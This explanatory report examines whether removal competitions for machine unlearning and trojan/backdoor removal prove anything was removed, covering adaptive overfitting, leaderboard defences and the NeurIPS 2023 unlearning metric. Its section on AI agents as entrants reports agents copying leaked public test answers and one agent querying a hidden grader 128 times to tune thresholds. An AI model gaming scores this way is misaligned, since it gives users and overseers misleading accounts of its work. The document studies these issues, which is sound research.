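# Whether public competitions can show that something has been removed from a trained AI model

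## What removal competitions ask for, and what a winning score is taken to prove

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that are learned from data. Model editing means changing the weights after training to remove or alter something specific. It includes rewriting stored facts, removing hidden behaviours that somebody has planted, and unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of chosen training data or knowledge. Since 2022, university researchers, technology companies and a US government agency have run public removal competitions. The organisers set every entrant the same task, score the entries by a fixed formula and publish a ranking. People who see the ranking may conclude that the winning method removes what it was meant to remove.

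### Why anyone removes something from a trained model

Privacy is the most common motive. A person whose photograph went into the training data may ask a company to delete it, and European data protection law gives people a right to be forgotten. NeurIPS (2023), the machine-learning conference that hosted what its organisers believed to be the first unlearning competition, gave that right as the reason for holding one. Deleting the photograph from a database does not change the model. *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge* (Pedregosa and Triantafillou, 2023) points out that an outsider may still be able to work out from the model that the photograph was in the training data. Language models also memorise passages of text and can reproduce them. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers often discover this only after training, and that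 copyright holders may ask for removal too.

A developer may also want to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, such as instructions that would help somebody build a weapon. Pedregosa and Triantafillou list harmful data among the things unlearning might remove, along with outdated and mislabelled data. None of the four competitions in the table below asked entrants to remove hazardous knowledge.

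Planted behaviours are a security problem because many organisations take models from vendors or public repositories and cannot see how the models were trained. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, give the example of a system that detects intruders on a computer network. An attacker who tampers with its training data can teach it to ignore any traffic that carries a hidden mark.

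The obvious remedy in all these cases is to discard the model and train a new one without the offending data. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* that owners seldom do this because retraining costs more for larger models and would have to be repeated for each new batch of requests. The buyer of a model with a planted behaviour often cannot retrain it this way, because they do not have the training data.

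### The terms

The 2023 NeurIPS competition used a model that estimates a person's age from a photograph of their face, and most of the definitions use the same model as an example. The figures in the examples are invented.

The forget set is the data whose influence the editor wants to remove. If 50 of the 1,000 people in the training data withdraw their consent, their photographs are the forget set. The retain set is the data whose influence must stay, here the photographs of the other 950. A retrained model is one the developer trains from scratch on the retain set alone. It is the standard for perfect removal because the forget set had no influence on it.

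Let *D* be the training data, *S* the forget set and *A* the training procedure. The original model is *A*(*D*) and the retrained model is *A*(*D* without *S*). An unlearning method takes the original model, *S* and *D*, and produces an edited model. Triantafillou and colleagues judge the method by how close the edited model comes to the retrained one. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the photographs, so two retrained models will differ slightly. The comparison is therefore between a population of edited models and a population of retrained models.

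A membership inference attack uses a model's outputs to test whether a given example was in its training data. Suppose the age predictor gives its answer with 99 per cent confidence for one photograph of Anna, but with only about 70 per cent confidence for similar photographs of strangers. An attacker who sees this will guess that the model was trained on Anna's photograph.

Utility is how well the edited model still does its job. An age predictor that was right for 90 out of 100 new faces before the edit and only 60 afterwards has lost much of its utility. Making a model forget tends to reduce its utility, and the method also has to be fast. Pedregosa and Triantafillou illustrate these trade-offs with two extreme methods. Full retraining forgets completely and keeps the model useful, but it is slow. Adding random noise to the weights also makes a model forget, but it reduces utility. Competition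 scores therefore usually combine forgetting with utility, and organisers often limit running time.

A trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, an age predictor might work normally but answer "over 60" whenever a face has a small yellow sticker on the cheek. Trojan removal usually starts from less information than unlearning does. Someone who has to make a model unlearn 50 people's photographs has the photographs, but someone cleaning a suspect model may not know what the trigger looks like or whether there is one.

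### How a competition runs

Organisers publish a task, some practice data and usually a simple method to beat. Entrants submit attempts, and the organisers' computers score them. A web page called the public leaderboard shows these scores while the contest is open. The organisers compute the final ranking, called the private leaderboard, on data for which entrants received no feedback.

In the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), a contest in telling models with trojans from clean ones, entrants could submit predictions five times a day from 19 July and see their scores on a leaderboard that did not affect the final ranking. A separate test phase opened on 17 October. Organisers limit attempts because every score gives an entrant a little information about the hidden data. The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Competition Rules*, for a later contest on backdoors in language models, allow each team three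 entries a day per track during development and five in total per track in the test phase.

Entrants may hand in predictions, weights or code, and the choice affects what the organisers can learn.

A file of predictions is the simplest kind of entry to score. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 217 teams tried to reconstruct the triggers hidden in 45 models that forecast spacecraft data, and uploaded their answers as a file. This format works well when the task is to find something, but it is less suited to removal. According to the Anti-BAD Challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios*, entrants receive compromised language models and send back corrected outputs. The organisers cannot tell from the outputs alone whether a team repaired the model or only screened the inputs, although they require code and a written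 report from the top three teams.

Ramakrishna and colleagues say that entrants typically submit weights, meaning the edited model itself, and explain why they avoided this for unlearning. Entrants cannot remove data they do not have, so the organisers would have had to release the private forget and retain sets. A team could then have taken the base model, trained it on the retain set alone and uploaded the result. That model would be free of the forget set and would score well, but the team would have shown nothing about how to remove data, with little compute, from a model that has already learned it.

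Code submission avoids this problem, because entrants hand in a program and the organisers run it on data the entrants never see. In the NeurIPS competition, the program received the trained age predictor, the forget set and the retain set, and had to produce new weights in roughly a fifth of the time retraining would take. Ramakrishna and colleagues ran entrants' Python scripts in the same way and discarded those that took too long. In TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, teams packed their software into sealed containers, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran on machines with no network connection. Reese and colleagues considered sending the test models to the teams but decided against it, because people might have solved the problem partly by hand. Even so, the TrojAI rules for removal let teams add a filter that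 catches or alters suspicious inputs while the model is in use, so an entry could score well with a trojan still in the weights.

The table lists the four competitions whose results are most relevant to removal. SemEval is a long-running series of shared tasks in language processing. The IEEE is an engineers' association, and its computing branch, the IEEE Computer Society (2023), funded the IEEE competition and announced the outcome.

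| Competition | Year | What entrants had to remove | Form of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE Trojan Removal Competition | 2022 | Trojans in image classifiers | Not given in the IEEE Computer Society's announcement |
| NeurIPS unlearning competition | 2023 | The influence of certain people's photographs on an age predictor | Code |
| SemEval-2025 Task 4 | 2025 | Stories and biographies that language models had memorised | Code |
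| TrojAI, removal rounds | 2024 | Trojans in image classifiers and language models | Code, in a sealed container |

### From first place to removal

Pedregosa and Triantafillou wanted their competition to compare unlearning methods on equal terms, which researchers could not do while each paper used its own measure, and to attract new methods. The second aim is easy to judge, since more than 1,100 teams entered and Triantafillou and colleagues describe a wide range of new algorithms among the entries. A new method is useful to researchers even if the score that brought it to their attention was a poor measure, because they can test the method again by other means.

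Whether the ranking is also good evidence is much harder to settle. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that the winning entries did better than established methods on the competition's measure, but that entrants had spent the contest improving them against that measure, while the established methods may have been developed for other uses.

Suppose, then, that a program comes first. Rank alone says only that it did better than the other entries, and the best of forty entries may still leave most of a trojan in place, so suppose that its score is high as well. To conclude that the program removes the thing, one has to accept four premises:

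1. The score would repeat on fresh data of the same kind.
2. The score measures removal.
3. The removal survives tests that the organisers did not run.
4. The ranking carries over to other models and other data.

The first premise is about luck and selection. In the IEEE competition, 44 teams made 1,706 valid submissions, an average of about 39 each. A team that tries many variants and keeps the one with the best score tends to pick one that happens to suit the test data, an effect known as adaptive overfitting. Competitions use private leaderboards to guard against this.

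A score can be repeatable and still fail the second premise. In a hypothetical competition on the age predictor, the organisers measure forgetting by the share of forget-set photographs that the edited model gets wrong, and disqualify any entry whose model becomes noticeably worse on other people. The winning program trains the model to give a wrong age for each of the 50 people who withdrew, and the model gets 98 per cent of their photographs wrong. The organisers repeat the exercise with 50 different people and the figure is 97 per cent, so the first premise holds.

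But a retrained model would not behave like that. It has never seen the 50 people, so it would estimate their ages as it would any stranger's, and would usually be right. (In the real NeurIPS competition, retrained models classified 85.6 per cent of the forget set correctly.) The winning program has instead made the model treat these people differently. Anyone who notices that it is unusually bad at estimating their ages can infer that their photographs were in the training data, which is what these people wanted to hide. More data of the same kind would never expose the fault, because the organisers would be applying the same mistaken formula each time.

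Something close to this happened in the Trojan Detection Challenge. After a participant found a loophole in the practice models, the *Addition to the competition rules* banned the use of such accidental clues, including differences in the Python classes of the model files and a leftover counter from training. A detector could rely on these clues without examining any trojans, and it would still score well on any further models that the organisers prepared in the same way.

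The third premise matters even when the measure is sensible, because organisers can run only so many tests. For unlearning, the test is often a membership inference attack, and Triantafillou and colleagues stress that the failure of a weak attack is little evidence of how well a method has unlearned. A stronger attack might succeed on the same model, or a relearning test might show that the supposedly removed knowledge returns quickly after a little further training. Similarly, for trojans, Reese and colleagues conclude that the methods tried in their programme can reduce the threat, but that a defender cannot be certain the model is clean afterwards.

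The IEEE Computer Society's announcement already gives reason to doubt the fourth premise, since it reports that some existing techniques work only on certain data sets or model designs. This matters because someone who uses a winning method will rarely be able to repeat the competition's test. The NeurIPS organisers compared each entry with 512 retrained models. A company that wants to delete 50 customers' photographs cannot do this, since retraining even once without them would already solve its problem. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that users could instead rely on a single evaluation done elsewhere, but only if there are strong indications that the method's performance does not change unexpectedly on new forget sets or new data.

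## How far a hidden test set protects against adaptive overfitting

A test score estimates a model's accuracy on data in general. An age predictor that gets 80 per cent of all faces right might get 79 or 81 per cent right in a particular sample of 4,000, because some samples are easier than others. Statisticians can put a limit on this error, but the usual limit applies only if nobody chose the model by looking at its scores on those same faces. Competition entrants look at their scores for weeks or months and change their programs in response, so whether a high score would repeat on fresh data depends partly on how much they have learned about the hidden data.

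### Why the usual guarantee fails

Suppose a test set has *n* examples and the organisers score *k* entries on it. Each entry has an error rate on the test set and a true error rate, which is the rate it would have on an unlimited supply of similar data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, limits how far apart the two are likely to be. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, begin their analysis of leaderboards with the version for *k* entries:

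probability that any score is off by more than ε ≤ 2*k* · exp(−2ε²*n*)

With 4,000 examples and one entry, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the score is within 2.1 percentage points of the truth. With 400 entries, there is the same chance that all 400 scores are within 3.5 points. Extra entries seem to cost very little. (Four hundred is a realistic number. The Trojan Detection Challenge's limit of five entries a day allowed each team about 450 before the test phase.)

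The calculation assumes that the team fixed all 400 entries before seeing any score. If the second entry depends on the first one's score, it also depends on which examples are in the test set, so those examples are no longer a fresh sample for judging it. Counting every entry the team might have submitted under any possible run of scores repairs the calculation, but that number grows very fast. A team that keeps or drops each of 400 earlier entries according to its score could end up with any of 2^400 combinations. With *k* = 2^400, the limit widens from 3.5 points to about 19, which is too wide to be useful.

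### The boosting attack

Blum and Hardt show that the danger is real with an attack that needs no skill at the task. Take a contest in which every label is 0 or 1 and the public leaderboard uses 4,000 hidden labels. The attacker does the following:

1. Submit 400 files of random guesses.
2. Read the 400 public scores. Each file has a true accuracy of 50 per cent, but the scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points.
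3. Keep the files that scored 50 per cent or better, which will be about 200.
4. For each label, take the majority vote of the kept files, and submit the result.

On average, the kept files match about 50.6 per cent of the public labels. Voting amplifies this tiny advantage. For a given public label, an average of about 101.3 of the 200 votes will be correct, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the majority is right about 57 per cent of the time. On any other data it is right 50 per cent of the time, because the attacker has learned nothing about the task. The gain grows roughly with √(*k*/*n*), so four times as many entries would roughly double it.

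Blum and Hardt's own experiment used 12,000 labels, 4,000 of them for the public leaderboard. The final submission scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but stayed at chance on the other 8,000, so a private leaderboard computed on the 8,000 would have exposed the overfitting. This is the main protection a private leaderboard offers, and it is complete against this attack. The public leaderboard can still mislead spectators, as well as honest teams choosing which entry to put forward.

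Code submission does not block the attack in principle, because a program can compute a fixed pseudo-random answer from each input without its author seeing the inputs. Random answers would fail on utility in a removal contest, but a team could use a milder version of the attack. It could submit one unlearning program with many different random seeds and settings, keep the versions that scored well and combine them.

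### Publishing less

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to give entrants less information. Their algorithm, the Ladder, keeps each team's best published error rate and handles a new entry like this:

1. Compute the entry's error rate on the public test set.
2. If it beats the best published rate by more than a margin η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

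Most random files now get the same score as before, so the attacker cannot sort the better half from the worse. The proof uses the same counting argument as above. An error rate between 0 and 1 can fall by η only about 1/η times, so far fewer sequences of published scores are possible, and Hoeffding's inequality again gives a useful bound across all of them.

The guarantee concerns the best entry so far. Define the leaderboard error as the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the published rate and the true error rate of the best entry up to then. With a suitable margin, the Ladder keeps this error, with high probability, to the order of

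(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3)

Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of (log *k*/*n*)^(1/2), even if the entrants fix all their entries in advance. They leave the gap between the two results as an open problem.

For 4,000 examples and 400 entries, the two expressions come to about 0.15 and 0.04, leaving out constants. An error of 15 percentage points would ruin most competitions, so the upper bound is too loose to give much assurance at this size. But it grows slowly with the number of entries. A hundred times as many would raise it only from 0.15 to 0.17, while √(*k*/*n*), which governs the attack on an ordinary leaderboard, would grow tenfold.

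Organisers would find it hard to choose η before a contest starts, so Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets the margin itself by checking whether the improvement is large compared with the random variation between the two entries' errors. They acknowledge that this test is a rule of thumb, since its assumptions also fail once entries depend on scores. In practice, even under an attack redesigned to exploit this version, the published error rate was off by no more than one would expect for the best-scoring of *k* random files.

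A small test set is harder to protect. *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) deals with biomedical contests, which may have only a few hundred patients. In the attack it describes, the entrant submits many models, each with one input variable. Whenever the Ladder publishes a new best score, the entrant learns that the latest variable helps on the public data. The entrant then adds the variable that produced the last improvement to the model and repeats the search with the remaining variables.

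One test of this attack used simulated data with 120 cases, about 40 of them in the public set, and 1,000 variables unrelated to the outcome. After ten rounds, the published mean squared error was about 0.4. On fresh data it would have been close to 1, the error from always predicting the average. The ten rounds take nearly 10,000 entries, so the attack works only if the organisers set no limit on entries.

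Chaibub Neto and colleagues propose adding noise to the published score. Their LadderBoot algorithm averages the score over a few random resamplings of the test data, which makes small improvements hard to detect. They also recommend limiting entries or rejecting near-duplicates, because an entrant can still average out the noise by submitting the same model many times.

The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and co-authors published in 2015, also adds noise but releases even less information. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the hidden data. When the two roughly agree, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden data. When they disagree, it returns the hidden score with noise added and counts that answer toward a fixed limit.

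### What happened in real competitions

The attacks show how severe adaptive overfitting could be. To find out how severe it usually is, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined the records of Kaggle, the most widely used platform for machine-learning competitions, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). Kaggle computes a public and a private score for every entry, on separate parts of the test set. If teams have adapted to the public part, their public scores should be better than their private ones.

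The study covers 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 entries. In the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, Roelofs and colleagues looked for overfitting at three levels of detail.

They first plotted private accuracy against public accuracy for every entry. Widespread overfitting would show up as public scores that keep rising while private scores level off. The points lay close to the line where the two are equal in 33 of the 34 contests, including one on predicting voting outcomes that drew more than 35,000 entries.

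Public and private accuracy agreed less closely among the top tenth of entries by public score, which had the most opportunity to adapt, than among all entries. In a contest run by the insurer Allstate, public accuracy overstated private accuracy, but only by about one percentage point. In a speech recognition contest, private accuracy was higher by about the same amount.

In their most sensitive test, Roelofs and colleagues checked whether the gaps in accuracy between the two parts of the test set were larger than chance would produce. For each entry, they calculated how often a gap as large as the real one would arise if the entry's mistakes were divided at random between the two parts. Surprisingly large gaps were more common than expected by chance, and most common among the top tenth of entries, which suggests some overfitting. But with a test set of 200,000 examples, even a trivial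 gap is statistically significant, and the calculation assumes that entries are independent, although many teams use the same software. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that overfitting may well have occurred but that its effect was typically below one point of accuracy.

A few contests showed large gaps between public and private scores. The organisers of one, which involved detecting the type of surface under a robot, confirmed that their public and private parts were not random halves of the same data. Another had a public test set of just 90 examples. A third had about 4,000 examples, but all were brain recordings from the same seven people. Two more had private sets of 209 and 100 examples. Roelofs and colleagues do not count any of these as cases of adaptive overfitting, and suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

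Researchers have offered two explanations for why entrants overfit so much less than they could. Blum and Hardt suggest that a team is in effect running the Ladder on itself if it uses the leaderboard only to check whether its latest entry is clearly better than its previous best. Others have pointed out that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so there are fewer distinct entries than the number submitted.

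Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting reuse of a test set makes results more reliable. Their data cannot settle this, because Kaggle already restricted how often teams could submit. The safest reading is that honest entrants rarely inflate their scores by much when submissions are limited and the test set is large.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) reports an average difference of 5 to 10 per cent between public and private scores. This is compatible with the previous study, although the figure looks worse. The percentage is a share of the range of public scores in the contest, so if the worst team has 40 per cent accuracy and the best has 90, the difference is 2.5 to 5 percentage points. The average also counts differences in both directions, so ordinary sampling noise raises it.

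The outliers show that a hidden test set gives no protection against a change in the world, and little protection if it is tiny. In M5, a contest on forecasting sales at Walmart, many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05. This improved their public scores, and sales had risen in June in earlier years, but they did not rise as expected in June 2016. Some teams in the public top 100 fell far down the ranking, and other teams climbed between 1,000 and 5,000 places. In a contest on classifying brain tumours from scans, organisers had only about 310 samples, and the entries were barely distinguishable from random guesses.

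Scores can also hold up on new data even if ranks do not. Blum and Hardt compared the ten best public entries in a Kaggle contest on photo quality, using 8,400 private examples. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only the entries ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the leader. A team's place within the top seven was therefore very weak evidence of its merit.

### Picking the best of many attempts

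A score can be too high even if nobody has learned anything from earlier scores. Suppose 100 teams submit equally good programs, each with a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and the private test set has 4,000 examples. If their errors were independent, the winner would score about 81.6 per cent by luck alone. Real entries resemble each other, which reduces the effect, but the winner's score will still tend to fall somewhat on fresh data, even if the leaderboard was private.

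The effect is stronger when an entrant can make many attempts and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of answers, let a few favoured companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish a score only for the version they chose to release. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, which on the Arena's scale corresponds to winning about 64 per cent of votes against an equally good model. The researchers then entered several versions on the real site and found that a company could gain an advantage even when the versions were identical.

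Random variation in the scoring has the same result. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a contest for coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and run code. Its public leaderboard is based on 58 hidden tasks, and a team may submit once a day. An agent's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.5 tasks. A team that resubmitted the same agent every day for a month could expect its best score to be about three tasks, or five percentage points, above its average.

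Unlearning programs use random numbers, so one run of a program may score better than another. The organisers can average the scores from several runs of the same entry and require each team to name its final entry before the private scoring. Without such a rule, some of the difference between first and fifth place may come from how many times each team tried.

### AI agents as entrants

The Kaggle records that Roelofs and her co-authors studied date from when people had to write and test each entry themselves. Agents now do much of that work. NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* describes how three agents ran 850 experiments in March 2026 and helped a team win a Kaggle contest. Most such experiments use the team's own data and reveal nothing about the hidden set. But an agent can keep submitting entries without tiring, and will use as many official scores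 as the organisers allow.

The best evidence on whether this leads to overfitting is reassuring. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave an agent based on Anthropic's Claude eight machine-learning tasks. The agent changed a training program, trained a model, asked for the model's score on data the agent could not read, and decided what to try next, repeating this up to several hundred times per task. The researchers also scored the models on data kept out of this loop entirely, and the two scores stayed close on all eight tasks.

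The researchers then replaced the score with a single bit showing only whether the agent's new model had beaten the previous best. This is an even stricter version of the Ladder. The agent did as well as before or slightly better on every task. In the five classification tasks, its scores differed from those on the untouched data by at most 1.9 points.

Bertran and colleagues think this happens because good strategies are short. They had another agent compress each strategy into a note of 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, and gave the note to a fresh agent that had the training data but no access to the scores. In 38 of 41 cases, the fresh agent came within 5 per cent of the original performance or beat it. A note that short cannot hold much information about particular test examples, so the strategy it describes is likely to work on other data too.

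The result changed when the researchers let the agents read the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. For some tasks they also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels, to make overfitting easier. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation score was more than 10 per cent better than the score on the untouched data. Often the agents had trained on the examples meant for testing.

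Agents do this without being told to win at all costs. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, put the public test answers in the agent's working folder and had a simulated user keep asking for a better score. In a first trial with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, all ten runs reached 100 per cent on the public data, but accuracy on hidden data averaged about 81 per cent.

They then tested 13 agents on 34 tasks from Kaggle. Agents exploited the public answers in 403 of 1,326 runs, mostly by copying them into the predictions or training on them. Stronger agents exploited them more often. In separate tests, greater user pressure moved the first exploit from about round 20 to round 4, and an explicit instruction not to exploit the answers cut the exploitation rate from 100 to 8.3 per cent.

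Keeping a contest's answers hidden blocks this route, but agents that can query the grader freely can still tune their submissions to the hidden test set. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) documents an agent, running the model GLM-5.2, that had trained legitimate classifiers and then needed a threshold for each of three data sets. It wrote a loop that queried the official grader 128 times with candidate thresholds and kept whichever scored best on the hidden test set. An automated judge still passed the work as valid.

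Agents also overfit to their own data, which mainly hurts the entrant. Clark, in *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions*, ran two agents on three past DrivenData contests. In a contest on identifying animals in photographs, the final entry from Claude Opus 4.5 would have ranked 51st of 573, while an earlier version of that entry would have ranked 20th. The agent had planned to check its models on five different splits of the data but used only one. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports a similar loss on MLE-bench, a benchmark built from Kaggle contests. Agents would win medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they chose their final entry by its test score instead of their own validation score.

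The agents' persistence alone has not made adaptive overfitting much worse where researchers have measured it, but it does make the rules more important. A submission limit that few human teams would have reached may now be the only thing that stops an agent from searching for the best score. Organisers also have to assume that an agent will find any answers they leave accessible.

### What counts as one test case in a removal contest

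None of these studies looked at removal contests. Judging by how those contests work, the reassuring results from Kaggle apply to them only in part.

In an ordinary image contest, each test photograph is a separate trial of the model, but a removal contest tests the removal program, which runs once for each forget set and each starting model. The organisers may test the edited model on thousands of photographs, but all those results come from a single removal. If the program happened to suit that forget set, the whole score will be too high. A contest with thousands of test images can therefore include only one or two independent tests of the program.

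Suppose, for example, that an unlearning program's true score varies from one forget set to another with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the organisers have 5,000 test photographs, each scored as a success or a failure.

| Design | Error from the choice of photographs | Error from the choice of forget set | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forget set, 5,000 photographs | 0.7 points | 5 points | 5.0 points |
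| 20 forget sets, 250 photographs each | 0.7 points | 1.1 points | 1.3 points |

Both rows have the same number of photographs. Under the first design, even a million photographs would leave an error of 5 points. An organiser who saw only the number of photographs would think the score was accurate to within about a point.

The nearest parallel on Kaggle is a contest that used brain recordings from seven people. Its 4,000 examples were grouped by person, and Roelofs and colleagues treated it as a contest with a very small test set. In trojan removal, the examples are grouped by poisoned model. Testing two repaired models on ten thousand images therefore measures those two models well but is a poor guide to how another repaired model would perform.

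With so few cases, entrants also have more room to overfit. A team might adjust its program's learning rate and number of training steps until they suit the one forget set behind the public score. This could happen without bad intent or thousands of entries. Bertran and his co-authors' finding that good strategies are short does not rule this out, since a short description can easily include two tuned numbers. Their tests used at least 5,000 separate validation examples, where tuning two numbers can cause little overfitting.

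Organisers can add test cases when new ones are easy to generate. The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a 2026 contest, tests programs on small neural networks with random weights. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a participant, marius_binner, asked whether teams could overfit to the 50 public networks. One entry had used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. The organisers replied that they would base prizes only on newly generated networks, and would use enough of them to separate closely matched entries. New cases are harder to produce for a removal contest, because somebody has to train each starting model and, if the contest tests unlearning, the retrained models as well.

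The shortage of cases also weakens the check that Roelofs and her co-authors relied on. If the public and private leaderboards use different photographs but the same forget set and the same starting model, a program tuned to that forget set will do equally well on both. Close agreement between the scores therefore doesn't show that the program would work on another forget set. A private split, including the one in the NeurIPS competition, can reveal this kind of overfitting only if it contains new removals, not just new images.

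## Forgetting as likeness to a retrained model: the NeurIPS 2023 unlearning competition

For the private split of the NeurIPS competition, the organisers divided the face data again at random before computing the final ranking, so every program had to remove a different group of people from the one used for its public score. This is a better check than using new test photographs, though it adds only one new test case.

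Whether a high score also meant the photographs' influence was gone depends on how the organisers defined and measured forgetting.

### The definition

With *D*, *S* and *A* again standing for the training data, the forget set and the training procedure, Triantafillou and colleagues call an unlearning method *U* (ε, δ)-unlearning if two inequalities hold for every set *R* of possible models:

Pr[*A*(*D* without *S*) ∈ *R*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *S*, *D*) ∈ *R*] + δ

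Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *S*, *D*) ∈ *R*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*A*(*D* without *S*) ∈ *R*] + δ

Unlearning and retraining must produce any given kind of model with similar probability. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows for rare exceptions. If both are 0, edited and retrained models have exactly the same distribution, which full retraining achieves by definition.

*R* can be any group of models that an outsider might look for, such as all those that give Anna's correct age group a probability above 95 per cent. Suppose 10 per cent of retrained models belong to this group and δ is 0. With an ε of 0.1, the share among edited models must lie between about 9 and 11 per cent. With an ε of 2, it could be from 1.4 to 74 per cent. An outsider who finds that a model belongs to the group may then learn a good deal about how its owner produced it.

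The inequalities come from differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much one person's data can affect the result of a computation. Differential privacy requires them to hold for all data sets. The organisers' *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023) acknowledges that their version is weaker because it fixes both the data set and the forget set. A method with a small ε for 50 particular people may do badly for another 50. The paper also points out that a developer who trains a model with strong enough differential privacy does not need to edit it, because the untouched model already satisfies the definition for any small forget set.

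### From 1,024 models to one number

Nobody can check every possible set *R*, because even a small image model has millions of weights. In *Are we making progress in machine unlearning?*, the competition's lead organiser, Triantafillou (2024), presents the practical alternative as a game. Somebody secretly picks either an edited or a retrained model, and an auditor guesses which it is. After about a thousand rounds, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of retrained models that the auditor called edited, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of edited models that the auditor called retrained.

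If a method is (ε, δ)-unlearning, no auditor can make both rates small, however much computing power they have:

FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 − δ and FNR + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ

Solving for ε gives the smallest value that is compatible with the auditor's record:

ε = max{ log((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR), log((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR) }

Suppose an auditor has an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, and δ is close to 0. The two expressions are log(0.9/0.2), or about 1.50, and log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.08. ε is the larger of the two, about 2.08.

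The organisers played this game separately for each photograph in the forget set, because some photographs are harder to forget than others. They scored an entry as follows:

1. They ran the entrant's program 512 times and set the 512 edited models against 512 retrained ones.
2. They showed one forget-set photograph to all 1,024 models and recorded the probability *p* that each gave to the correct age group. They then converted *p* to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1. A probability of 70 per cent becomes 0.85, and 99 per cent becomes 4.6.
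3. They tried many simple rules for telling the two groups of numbers apart. Some rules used a single threshold. Others used two, and assigned everything between them to whichever group was more tightly bunched.
4. They computed ε for each rule and kept the largest, because a method has to withstand the strongest attack.
5. They converted that ε into points and averaged the points over all photographs in the forget set. This average is the forgetting score.
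6. They multiplied the forgetting score by two utility ratios: the edited models' accuracy on the retain set divided by that of the retrained models, and the same ratio for a separate test set.

The points halve each time ε increases by 0.5. For each ε, the last column gives the success rate of an attack that makes both kinds of mistake equally often, assuming δ is 0.

| ε for one photograph | Points | How often a balanced attack is right |
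|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 50 to 62% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 62 to 73% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.25 | 73 to 82% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0.125 | 82 to 88% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 0.0625 | 88 to 92% |
| 6 to 6.5 | 0.0002 | Over 99% |

A photograph with an ε of 2.08 falls in the fifth band and earns 0.0625 points. (Triantafillou and colleagues number the bands from 1 in their text, but print a rounding formula that starts at 0 and would double all the points. The organisers' 2023 document settles the matter, since it gives 1 point for the best band.)

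Suppose a program's forgetting score is 0.10, and its edited models are 98 per cent as accurate as retrained models on the retain set and 97 per cent as accurate on the test set. The program's final score is 0.10 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.095.

With 512 models of each kind, the smallest measurable error rate above zero is 1 in 512, so the largest finite ε is about 6.24. If a rule separated the two groups perfectly, the organisers set ε to infinity. If exactly one of its error rates was zero, they discarded the rule, assuming that a larger sample would have produced a few errors. They also used the measured error rates without confidence bounds to save computing time.

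### The contest and its entries

The competition ran on Kaggle from 11 September to 30 November 2023, and 1,121 teams made 1,923 submissions. The model was a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, trained to sort faces into ten age groups. It classified 96.4 per cent of test photographs correctly. The forget set was about 2 per cent of the training photographs. All the pictures of each person went into the same set, as they would if that person asked for deletion. The public forget set came from only two of the ten age groups, and nearly all of it from the most common one, so the contest tested a fairly narrow kind of deletion request.

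Each program ran on hidden face images and had eight hours to edit 512 models, or about 56 seconds per model. The organisers published the general scheme in August but kept the attacks and how the outputs were converted secret until the contest ended, so nobody could tailor a program to them.

The published scheme was enough to influence how people designed their programs. *NeurIPS 2023 Competition* describes how Ahn, Lee and colleagues developed the program that finished eighth. They began with the organisers' baseline, fine-tuning, which trains the original model a little longer on the retain set alone in the hope that it will forget the rest. This baseline scored about 0.046. They then tried more than a dozen changes and kept those that raised the score. Their finished program averaged about 0.094.

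That is twice the baseline but still far from 1. If every photograph had the same ε, a score of 0.094 would correspond to an ε of about 2, at which a balanced attack is right 88 per cent of the time. But this attack uses the outputs of 512 edited and 512 retrained models for the photograph in question, and a real outsider would seldom have anything like that.

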